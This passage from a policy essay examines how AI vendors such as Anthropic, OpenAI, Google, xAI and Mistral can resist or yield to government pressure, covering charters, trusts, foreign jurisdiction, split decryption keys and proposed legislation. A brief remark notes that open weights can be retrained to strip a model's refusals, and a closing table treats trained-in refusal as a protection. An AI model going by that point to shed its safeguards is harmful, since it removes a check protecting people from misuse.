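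A published purpose is also supposed to show outsiders when a company gives in to the state, but "responsible" development is too vague for that. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Department of War opposite answers, and each could call its own responsible. Anthropic's dispute was easy to follow because of its two specific bans, and any company can publish a list of forbidden uses without becoming a PBC. xAI's case suggests that outsiders may not even notice when a company drops its purpose entirely.

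A stock market listing makes such promises somewhat easier to enforce. If a listed vendor told investors that it forbade mass surveillance while secretly permitting it, those who bought shares in reliance on that statement could sue for fraud. But federal securities law lets agency heads exempt companies from some duties to keep accurate books when those companies cooperate with them on national security. A listing also exposes a vendor to another federal regulator and gives officials a quick way to hurt it. A hostile post by the president can cut its share price within minutes, and the founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027.

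Neither a public benefit charter nor a mission trust exempts a vendor from a valid order, a prosecution or the loss of a licence. By June 2026, appointees of Anthropic's trust held a majority of its board, and the company still shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter. A board chosen differently would have had the same reasons to obey.

### The levers that a mission adds

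A charitable parent gives officials another way to put pressure on the company. An attorney general who accepts undertakings from the company can later accuse it of breaking them, and one who supervises a charity can ask a court to remove its directors. Letitia James called the National Rifle Association a terrorist organisation in 2018, while running for attorney general of New York. In 2020, after winning the office, she used her authority over non-profit organisations to ask a court to dissolve it. A judge dismissed the dissolution claims but let the rest of the case proceed, and in 2024 a jury found that the group's longtime leader had misspent its money. The case had merit, but it also gave an elected official power over a political opponent.

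Delaware and California elect their own attorneys general, so a faction in Washington does not automatically control either office. An independent attorney general might help OpenAI resist by objecting to a concession that betrayed the foundation's purpose. The federal government could still put pressure on the foundation by threatening the tax exemption it depends on. During a dispute with Harvard University in 2025, President Trump said he would take away the university's tax exemption. Federal law forbids a president to ask the Internal Revenue Service to investigate a particular taxpayer, but an organisation under threat may not want to rely on that protection.

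Anthropic's trust gives the state less leverage. It is not a charity, and its share has almost no monetary value, so a tax official has little to threaten. But this also means that no public official has a clear duty to defend its purpose.

The state could direct the Carl Zeiss foundation in Jena from inside. The physicist Ernst Abbe set it up in 1889, and it came to own the Zeiss optical works and the Schott glassworks. Its statute of 1896 protected employees' rights and ruled out discrimination by descent, religion or party. No investor could buy the companies, but Abbe had entrusted the foundation's administration to a ministry of the local state, which also sent a commissioner to oversee the managers. When the Nazis took over the government of Thuringia in 1932, they gained control of the foundation's administration without having to change its statute. Zeiss supplied the German military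 and used forced labour during the war. Privately owned companies did the same, so the foundation may not have changed the outcome, but it did not protect the firm from whoever controlled the ministry. Yandex's Public Interest Foundation, whose board came partly from Russian institutions, had a similar weakness.

### Why Anthropic refused in 2026

Anthropic refused the Department of War and linked the refusal to its purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the company's position that removing its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". This is some evidence that the mission mattered, but the quotation comes from a declaration filed in a lawsuit, where a company has reason to present its conduct as principled. In his emails to the department, Amodei relied heavily on what Claude could not yet do reliably, which any manufacturer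 might say about its product.

There is less evidence that the trust mattered. No known account describes the trustees discussing the ultimatum or instructing the board. When Liddell joined in February 2026, Anthropic listed six directors. The trust can have chosen at most three of them, because the others were the two Amodeis and the investors' representative. Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed, did not join until April, and the founders' 50.1 per cent share did not exist yet either. Anthropic therefore refused the ultimatum before most of its present defences were in place. The trustees may still have influenced the decision informally, or directors may have expected their support.

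Comparing the four vendors that faced the same clause helps to test the other explanations.

| Vendor | Legal form in early 2026 | Main power over the board | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a mission trust | Shared by founders, investors and trust | Refused |
| OpenAI | PBC under a charitable foundation | Foundation | Accepted, with its own controls |
| Google | Ordinary corporation | Founders, through special shares | Accepted |
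| xAI | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk | Accepted |

OpenAI's acceptance shows that a public purpose and a supervising body are not enough to make a company refuse. Founder control is not enough either, since the founders of Google and xAI could have refused without fearing their stockholders but did not. Founder control lets a few people refuse, and whether they do depends on what they believe. According to TIME, Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter when he worked there. In 2026 OpenAI signed, while Amodei, by then running another company, refused. This suggests that the people in charge mattered more than the documents.

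Anthropic could afford to give up its contract with the department because it had money from other customers and investors. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $50 million every six months. That was about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The company had also raised $30 billion that February. Its finances explain less well why it persisted when Hegseth threatened to make other customers leave, which by its own estimate could have cost it billions. Nor was wealth enough to make every vendor refuse, since Google, which was far richer, signed.

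Staff opinion probably pushed in the same direction. Anthropic recruits people who care about AI safety, and many could easily have left for other jobs if it had given in. But more than 600 Google employees urged their company to refuse, and Google did not. Anthropic most plausibly refused because its founders already held strong views and it had enough commercial income to act on them. The charter may have strengthened the founders' resolve, but they also wrote it, so its separate influence is hard to detect. A better test would be a case where the founders wanted to give in and the trust stopped them, or where the founders had left.

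### Designing a charter against state pressure

A vendor could recruit trustees in several countries, so that no single government could arrest or prosecute a majority of them. The trustees could keep appointing directors who would refuse a government's demands, but that government could still reach the company's directors, engineers and data centres. The United States also limits foreign control of companies that hold security clearances. If foreigners chose most of a vendor's board, the vendor could lose its classified work, and officials would gain a respectable reason to exclude it.

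The charter could require the company to tell the trustees about any government demand within, say, two days, and to publish it when the law allowed. It would have to cover informal requests as well as orders, or officials could avoid disclosure by making their demands over the phone. A charter cannot override a secrecy order, and to see classified demands the trustees would need security clearances, which the government could refuse or withdraw. Publishing every request would also discourage officials from passing on useful warnings about spies or flaws in a model.

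Some companies have tried to get around secrecy with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order of a certain kind. They stop making the statement once they receive one. Apple put a canary in a report in November 2013 and left it out of later reports. Readers could not be sure what the omission meant, and a court might treat a deliberate omission as a disclosure. A canary also covers only the demands the company anticipated.

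A vendor could require the trustees' consent for a short list of irreversible acts, such as handing over model weights or training a model to favour a political party. Stockholders would have to lose their power to overrule the trustees on these matters, because leaders under pressure could otherwise use it to get around them. This would protect against a chief executive who gave in alone. But it would also make five little-known people an obvious target, and nobody could correct them if they were captured.

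Delaware allows a purpose trust to name who may enforce it. Anthropic could add a civil liberties group or a university to its trust's current enforcers, the company and its stockholders, so that someone with no financial interest could ask a court to reverse a decision to give in to the state. The outside enforcer would need to know what had happened, and a vendor would be reluctant to give outsiders with their own political aims a permanent right to sue it. Naming several groups with opposing politics would make it harder for one faction to take over that right, but it would also lead to more lawsuits over ordinary government contracts.

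## Whether vendors in different countries protect against capture by one government

A charter cannot exempt a vendor from its own government's orders, but a vendor based in another country may not be subject to those orders. Suppose a government buys AI from an American, a French and a South Korean company. A faction in Washington can threaten the American executives with prosecution, but would need help from the French and South Korean governments to threaten the other companies' executives in the same way. In the earlier example with four vendors and a shared lever, the chance that all four yield fell from 0.21 to about 0.07 when the lever worked on only three of them.

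That lower figure assumes that the fourth vendor decides independently. Foreign registration does not guarantee this, because a company can be registered in one country, store its weights in a second and buy its chips from a third.

### Where an AI vendor is

The government of the country where a vendor is registered can give it orders, and the courts there can replace its directors. Police can arrest executives and engineers in the countries where they live. Whoever controls a data centre can switch it off and may be able to copy the weights stored there. A chip supplier's government can stop new deliveries, investors can withhold money, and the government of a country where the vendor has many customers can stop it from selling there.

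| | Anthropic | Google | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Delaware | Delaware | France | Cayman Islands parent, Chinese operating companies |
| Leaders and staff | Mostly San Francisco | California, with the main AI laboratory run from London | Mostly Paris | Mostly Hangzhou |
| Model weights | Closed | Closed for the best models, open for some smaller ones | Mostly open | Partly open |
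| Data centres | Mostly in the US, largely rented | Its own, in many countries | Near Paris and in Sweden, some still being built, plus rented capacity | Mostly in China |
| Chips | Google, Amazon, Nvidia | Its own designs, Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia, Chinese designs |
| Investors | A trust elects most directors, founders cast 50.1% of votes on other matters; Amazon, Google, Gulf funds | Founders control the votes; public shareholders | Founders, ASML, Samsung, EU-backed and American funds | Public shareholders; a Chinese state fund in one subsidiary |
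| Customers | Worldwide | Worldwide | Europe, Asia and North America | Mostly in China; open models used worldwide |

Mistral is a French developer that promotes its independence from both the United States and China. In September 2026, Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that the company had raised €3 billion. Samsung led the round, and finanzen.at's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein* (2026) lists Luxembourg, funds managed by BlackRock, Nvidia and the American firm Andreessen Horowitz among the other investors. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025, when Mistral was worth €11.7 billion. That buys only about 11 per cent of the company, although Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* calls ASML the majority shareholder.

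None of these investors obviously controls Mistral, but it depends on American suppliers. Its new data centre near Paris is to hold 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the US government could delay Mistral's next order.

Operating in several countries can also expose a vendor to more governments, because a government can pressure any vendor that needs something the government controls. A British government could pressure the researchers in Google's London laboratory, and an American one could pressure the parent company.

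### How laws reach vendors abroad

American export rules can apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can require a licence for an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or equipment, as all the leading chip factories do. In 2020 the first Trump administration extended the rule to chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC then stopped taking Huawei's orders. The Biden administration extended the rule to advanced AI chips in 2022, to slow China's military use of AI.

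In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to apply the same idea to model weights. Its rule would have required a licence to send a closed model's weights to most countries, even if the model was trained abroad, as long as the training used more than 10²⁶ operations and advanced chips covered by the American rules. The Trump administration announced in May, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. A later president could revive it and claim authority over a closed model that Mistral trained in France. The directive that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 went further in one respect, because it treated access to a model as an export.

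The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce the customer data they control, wherever they store it, but it gives nobody the power to make a vendor supply or retrain a model. The Act ended a dispute that began in 2013, when American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. Under the Act, prosecutors still need a warrant for the contents of messages, and a provider can ask a court to consider a conflict with foreign law. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without French approval, though he said it had not happened.

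China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work. Chinese officials say the law also protects people's rights, and some scholars doubt that it obliges companies to spy abroad. But no Chinese court would reliably stop an intelligence agency from misusing the law, and that matters more than its exact wording. A European ministry that sent its documents to Alibaba's servers in China would have to assume that Chinese agencies could read them. If the ministry ran a published Alibaba model on its own isolated computers, Alibaba would have no documents to hand over.

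### Britain's secret notice to Apple

In January 2025 the British Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group challenging the notice in court, describes such notices as secret orders that make a company change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. The notice covered iCloud, Apple's online storage, including backups that customers can encrypt so that even Apple cannot read them. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reported that, on the facts a tribunal assumed for the case, the notice applied to iCloud users everywhere. It also reported that a 2024 law extends such notices to foreign companies with British users.

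The Home Office wanted to keep the access it had before Apple introduced this encryption. Officials would still need a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to obtain data. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain in February rather than comply, and challenged the notice the next month. By then somebody had leaked the notice to the *Washington Post*. Members of the US Congress wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, to argue against secret proceedings. Trump and his officials objected to the notice itself.

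By October 2025 the Home Office had issued a new notice limited to British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. American pressure had protected Americans, but British customers still could not use the feature. Apple has since brought a second complaint. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues, among other things, that Britain cannot order interception abroad and has treated it differently from other companies. In November 2026 the tribunal made the government admit it had issued the 2025 order. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* notes that the ruling does not reverse the order and the final hearing should follow in 2027.

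Apple could refuse because it could withdraw one feature from one country and keep its business there. An AI vendor that refused an order to record all its users' conversations might have to leave the country.

### Nexperia and its three governments

Nexperia, which makes basic chips for cars and household electronics, is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials later warned the Dutch government of further measures unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, which would include Nexperia.

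The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since it came into force in 1952. His order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year (Taylor Wessing, 2025). He could also block or reverse company decisions he considered harmful (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government said Zhang was improperly moving money and technology abroad, and that Europe might lose a supply of chips it would need in an emergency.

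A court suspended Zhang. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that individual members of Nexperia's board had asked the court to act and that ministers had no part in its decision. The court also transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. Wingtech's lawyers later presented Zhang as a successful businessman leading the company through geopolitical trouble.

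China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* quotes the head of the Chinese business saying that about 70 per cent of shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan. Honda had to stop making some cars. China lifted the block after Trump met President Xi Jinping, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension (The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*).

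Nexperia has in effect split in two. Its Chinese subsidiaries stopped obeying its headquarters in Nijmegen in October 2025 and have been finding Chinese suppliers. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan under a law against foreign sanctions (Techzine, *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion*). A Chinese court then froze Nexperia's shares in five subsidiaries until August 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

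In November the Dutch court forbade Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily business and told it to withdraw some of its Chinese claims (Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026)). Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, but it says the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Court-appointed officials are looking for new investors (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

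All three governments had recognisable aims in trade or security, and nothing suggests that a faction was trying to keep itself in power. The case partly supports the jurisdiction argument, since no government gained control of the whole company. But Nexperia could not refuse any of them without losing part of its business. If an AI vendor split in the same way, each half could keep a complete copy of the weights. That could leave two working vendors, each directed by a different government.

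### The trade-off for a state that buys abroad

A state that buys military or police AI from abroad gives its own factions less power over the vendor and gives a foreign government more. In the earlier example, any one of four models can block an order. If one of them comes from a foreign vendor that the domestic lever does not affect, the chance that a faction captures all four falls by 0.14. That benefit arises only if a faction tries, but a foreign government that captures its vendor can use that model to block every order.

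Let *a* be the chance per year that a domestic faction tries, *f* the chance per year that the foreign government interferes, *H* the harm from a successful takeover and *L* the harm from foreign interference. Ignoring other costs, the foreign vendor is worth having if:

0.14 × *a* × *H* > *f* × *L*

If *a* is 0.02 and *f* is 0.01, a takeover has to be about 3.6 times as harmful as the interference, which seems likely if the interference only stops the system for a day. If a conflict between the two countries raises *f* to 0.2, a takeover has to be about 71 times as harmful. These probabilities are invented, but the comparison suggests buying from countries with which war is very unlikely. The state can also reduce *L* by letting the foreign model's objection trigger a quick human review instead of stopping the order.

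Even an ally may cut off a service. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, arguing that the court had no authority over Americans or Israelis. By May the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. The court later decided to move to a German alternative.

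European governments increasingly want suppliers that the US government cannot cut off. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* links this demand to the export ban on Anthropic's models and reports that France and Switzerland are moving away from American software for government use. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

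For France, however, Mistral is a domestic vendor. A 2023 French law widened the government's power to requisition goods and services when the country faces a serious threat, and the state-owned bank Bpifrance has lent Mistral money. Buying from Mistral protects the French army from an American shutdown but offers little protection against a faction in Paris. A German ministry that buys the same model gains some protection against a faction in Berlin.

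### Protecting the state and protecting its citizens

A foreign vendor protects the state that buys from it by keeping the system running and the state's secrets safe. It protects that state's citizens from their own government only if it refuses to help with abuses.

A foreign vendor may have little reason to refuse. The Israeli company NSO Group supplied Poland's government with Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that studies digital surveillance, found that somebody had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, when he was running the opposition's election campaign. The leader of the ruling party admitted that Poland had Pegasus but denied using it against the opposition. Israel's defence ministry had to license NSO's exports, so a second government could also have objected. Whoever hacked Brejza did not need to capture NSO, because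 the company was willing to sell.

An official who wants to use a model for some abuse needs only one willing supplier, and he can ask more companies if he includes foreign ones. The people he targets may be unable to sue a foreign vendor in its home country, and they have no vote there.

### Local copies, open weights and shared control

States can reduce their dependence on a foreign vendor in several ways. The table shows which of a faction's four demands each one blocks.

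| Arrangement | Supply a model | Cut off a target | Alter a model | Hand over information or weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model hosted by the buyer | No | Blocks the foreign vendor, not the host | Blocks later changes from abroad, not by a host who holds usable weights | Protects records from the vendor; may expose weights to the host |
| Open weights run by the user | No | Yes, if the user has computers | Protects existing copies | Protects records; weights are already public |
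| Decryption key split between countries | Blocks new installations without enough key holders | No, and key holders can refuse access | Only if changes need the same approval | Protects stored weights, not weights in use |
| Multinational project | Yes, if every member must agree | Blocks one member alone, but not the host country | Yes, if every member must agree | Blocks a formal transfer, not theft |

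A closed model that runs on the buyer's own computers keeps working even if the vendor's government orders a shutdown, unless the model needs the vendor's permission each time it starts. But a domestic faction that controls those computers can use the model without the vendor knowing. The model also becomes outdated if the vendor stops sending new versions.

Open weights are most useful to a potential target, such as an opposition newspaper, because nobody can withdraw its copy remotely. The newspaper can also compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one to check that nobody has altered its copy, although this would not detect anything the developer might have hidden in the original.

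Running the model may be harder. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, which take up 675 gigabytes at one byte each, so the newspaper would need a server with several top-end AI chips, or would have to rent one from a cloud company that officials could pressure. The faction can also download the weights and retrain them to remove any refusals, so publishing them does nothing to stop misuse.

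Open models also lag behind the best closed ones. On Artificial Analysis's index of test results, the leading closed model scored 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi, the Chinese company with the leading open model, reported a score of 46.3 for it. A newspaper can summarise documents with the weaker model, but a government defending its networks may need the stronger one. Developers may also stop publishing their models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says in The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* that running Chinese models on Mistral's own computers creates little dependence, but that future upgrades are uncertain and export restrictions are possible. Mensch sells a competing product, but his concern is reasonable.

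A vendor can protect closed weights in storage by encrypting them and splitting the decryption key among, for example, three countries so that any two can reconstruct it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country receives a different point elsewhere on the line. If the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, the countries could receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere, so one country alone learns nothing about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which the results wrap around.

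A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, though, so the country where the computer is located may be able to copy them. Some chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. Requiring all three countries to agree prevents any two from misusing the key together, but it also lets any one of them block a new installation.

The keys that secure the internet's address system raise a similar problem. The organisation that manages them chooses key holders from many countries, but keeps the equipment at two sites, both in the United States.

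A multinational project puts more than the key under joint control. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco. A committee of the three governments supervises it and must agree unanimously, so no government can approve a sale of the technology alone. The same rule in an AI project could stop one government from releasing the weights or retraining the model alone. But a faction in the host country could still seize the data centre, and similar political movements might take power in all the allied countries.

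Joint control did not keep Urenco's technology secret either. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

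## Whether vendors should be able to refuse, and what would protect them

Charters, foreign owners and joint pledges would make it easier for a vendor to refuse its own government. A democracy might not want that, because vendors, unlike the government, are not elected.

### The democratic objection

Critics of refusal argue that vendors should not limit what the state may do with their models. They reason that elected officials, and the people who answer to them, decide how the state uses force and gathers intelligence, and that a vendor that sets such limits takes over part of that decision.

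American officials argued this way throughout the dispute with Anthropic. Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's statement that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command". Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

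Some company leaders agree. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to the company's contract to supply headsets to the US Army. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, answered that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

The political scientist Peter Feaver demands even more of soldiers in *Armed Servants* (2003), arguing that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. A general who thinks a policy foolish may advise against it but must then carry it out, because otherwise the voters' choice counts only when the generals approve. Voters have even less control over a software company than over a general. But a general is part of the state and commands its weapons, whereas a company may ordinarily decline to sell.

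Amodei accepted the first premise, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He disputed the second because, in his view, a company that declines to supply something is not deciding what the military does. Former CIA director Michael Hayden and other former officials told lawmakers that punishing an American firm for keeping its safeguards set a dangerous precedent. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. These former officials and officers could oppose the punishment without thinking that vendors should set limits, but they evidently did not see Anthropic as a threat to civilian control.

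Gene Sharp's *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) argues that every ruler depends on the cooperation of many people and institutions, who can bring him down by withdrawing it. This explains why refusal can work against a dictator, but not when refusal is right, because companies could use the same power against an elected government whose taxes they disliked.

The first premise also does not specify which elected officials should decide. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, so a secretary of war does not speak for every elected official when he demands "all lawful uses". Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former Pentagon official, argued in ChinaTalk's *Sen. Slotkin* that neither one secretary nor one company should decide how AI is used in life-and-death matters. She wants Congress to legislate so that a newcomer cannot make the rules "too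 onerous or too lax".

### When a refusal becomes a veto

Hegseth's two complaints about Anthropic are hard to reconcile. If the department had many other vendors, Anthropic had no veto. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, note that by May 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers even for its classified systems. Lockheed Martin said it expected minimal effects from dropping Claude because none of its work depended on a single language-model vendor. Similarly, when Google decided in 2018 not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, other contractors continued the project.

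In each case the vendor made a policy slower or more expensive to carry out but did not stop it. Elected officials face such delays and expenses all the time, for instance when good engineers will not work for the government.

If every capable vendor refuses the same use, however, the state cannot buy a capable model for it and would have to build its own or adapt a weaker open one. The second premise is then largely true, because a handful of chief executives would have settled a question of public policy. Refusal is therefore hardest to justify when the state cannot get around it, which is also when it protects people best.

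The conflict is less severe if vendors refuse only things that officials have no right to order. No president has authority to falsify an election, so voters lose nothing if every vendor refuses to help him do it. The conflict is also less severe if elected representatives can overrule the vendors. A refusal that lasts only until Congress votes or a court gives final judgment delays a decision but doesn't take it away permanently.

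The timing of a refusal also matters. If a vendor states its limits before signing, the department has a chance to buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch vendors. The government's complaint about uncertainty is strongest when a vendor objects during an operation, because the commander may then have no alternative.

The objection does not apply to some demands officials might make, such as telling a vendor to cut off a newspaper or to make its public chatbot praise the ruling party. Voters never gave the executive those choices, so a vendor that refuses is not usurping the executive's authority.

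### Three narrower rules

A vendor could follow a rule that limits what it may refuse, rather than refusing whatever it thinks wrong. Under a lawfulness rule, it would refuse only unlawful orders, just as soldiers must refuse plainly illegal ones. Under an entrenchment rule, it would refuse only to help a ruler stay in power illegitimately, for example by disabling the opponents or courts that could remove him. Under an approval rule, it would refuse any new use that the legislature has not approved.

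| Rule | Lawful but new surveillance | Disputed election | Urgent military need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Help | Unclear while lawyers disagree | Help |
| Entrenchment | Help, unless officials target opponents | Refuse | Help |
| Approval | Refuse until Congress acts | Unclear, because old emergency laws are broad | Refuse, unless the rule has an exception |

An agency could buy location records from data brokers and ask a vendor to use its model to work out where every resident goes and whom they meet. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant when police demand such records from a phone company, but it did not decide whether agencies may buy them. A vendor that follows the lawfulness rule would probably have to help. The entrenchment rule would stop the vendor from helping only once officials asked for a list of opposition organisers, and by then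 the system would exist.

The approval rule works better here, though silence from Congress can be hard to interpret. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying this kind of data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it, so Congress had neither approved the practice nor forbidden it. Under the approval rule, the vendor would refuse, and officials would have to ask Congress openly for permission.

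The disputed election has a partial precedent. An order drafted for President Trump in December 2020 would have directed the defence secretary to seize voting machines, but Trump never signed it. Suppose a president did sign such an order and wanted an AI model to plan the seizure. Federal law makes it a crime to station troops where an election is taking place, except to repel armed enemies of the United States. Government lawyers might argue that this does not cover seizing machines from a warehouse after the vote, and a court might need days to rule. The approval rule has a similar weakness. The Insurrection Act of 1807 gives presidents broad power to use troops at home, so a president could claim that Congress had already approved his order.

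In 2026, Slotkin proposed keeping uniformed troops away from voting locations and stopping them from collecting ballots and voting machines, but she told ChinaTalk that her colleagues voted the proposals down. She considers such collection already illegal, and some colleagues may have thought a second ban unnecessary. A clear statute would still have helped a vendor that needed to know within hours whether an order was lawful.

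Under the entrenchment rule, the vendor must refuse at once. But the president may have won, and the danger may come from armed supporters of the loser. A vendor could avoid judging who won by listing in advance the acts it will not help either side with, such as taking ballots from local officials, detaining legislators or defying a final court order.

In an urgent military case, a base might expect an attack by hundreds of drones within hours, and its commander might want a model to select and shoot them down without waiting for a person. The vendor could help under both the lawfulness and entrenchment rules, but a strict approval rule could lead to deaths. The vendor could make an exception for emergencies abroad if the department told Congress within 48 hours and stopped using the model this way after 60 days unless Congress approved. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets the same two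 time limits for sending troops into hostilities. An exception for emergencies at home would be riskier, because a faction would probably declare such an emergency.

Anthropic, however, refused in such a case mainly because it thought Claude could not yet choose targets reliably. An aircraft maker may likewise warn that a plane cannot carry a certain load. The democratic objection has little force against this kind of warning, because winning an election does not make a model more accurate.

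The entrenchment rule seems the best minimum for all vendors to share. It leaves soldiers and intelligence officers free to do nearly everything the law allows, and winning an election doesn't give an official the right to cancel the next one. The approval rule suits a vendor acting alone, because the state can use other suppliers while Congress considers the question.

### What Congress was considering in November 2026

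New limits would most likely come through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets military policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, and that the weapons record how they chose their targets. It would forbid the Pentagon to let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

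Most of this language comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. One of those, by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would restrict it directly, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Such limits would bind the department whichever vendor it used, but would not stop officials from punishing a vendor for refusing something else.

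Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that staff were negotiating a compromise version of the NDAA in mid-November. The House had passed its bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 in July. The Senate's bill, S. 4784, had stalled that month when a motion to begin debate fell short, 50 to 46. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not finished.

Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicted that the bill would probably pass, with no vote before December. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was unsure, however, that Trump would sign it. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Settling them together could delay the AI rules for reasons unrelated to AI.

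Democrats won at least 255 of 435 House seats in November and, with allied independents, at least 55 of 100 in the Senate. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so his rules could return next year if the present bill dies. But most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

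Investigations need only a majority, so the new Congress will find it easier to expose pressure on vendors than to outlaw it. Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, promises to have senior officials testify publicly more often and to restore the subcommittee for oversight and investigations. He also wants to examine contracts and other financial support for private companies.

### Seven possible protections

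A faction that controls both chambers and the presidency can repeal any statute, so the table shows how much of each protection would remain before a repeal.

| Protection | Demands it covers | Speed | If the faction controls the courts | If it controls the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing and reasons before a designation | All four, but only against this penalty | Days or weeks | Leaves a written record but no remedy | Lasts until repeal |
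| Court approval for forced alteration | Altering a model, and surrendering weights if the law includes it | Before any change | Fails | Lasts until repeal |
| Notice to Congress | All four, if the law includes informal demands | Days for notice, months for a new law | Works | Depends on the minority party |
| Publication of demands | All four, apart from lawful secrets | Hours or weeks | Works unless judges enforce silence | Lasts until repeal |
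| Job security for procurement officials | Mainly supplying a model | At once, if an official will not sign | Weak | Lasts until repeal |
| Whistleblower law | All four | Disclosure at once, a remedy after months | Weak | Lasts until repeal |
| Refusal trained into the model | Harmful uses of a supplied model | At once | Works until someone retrains the model | Works until someone retrains the model |

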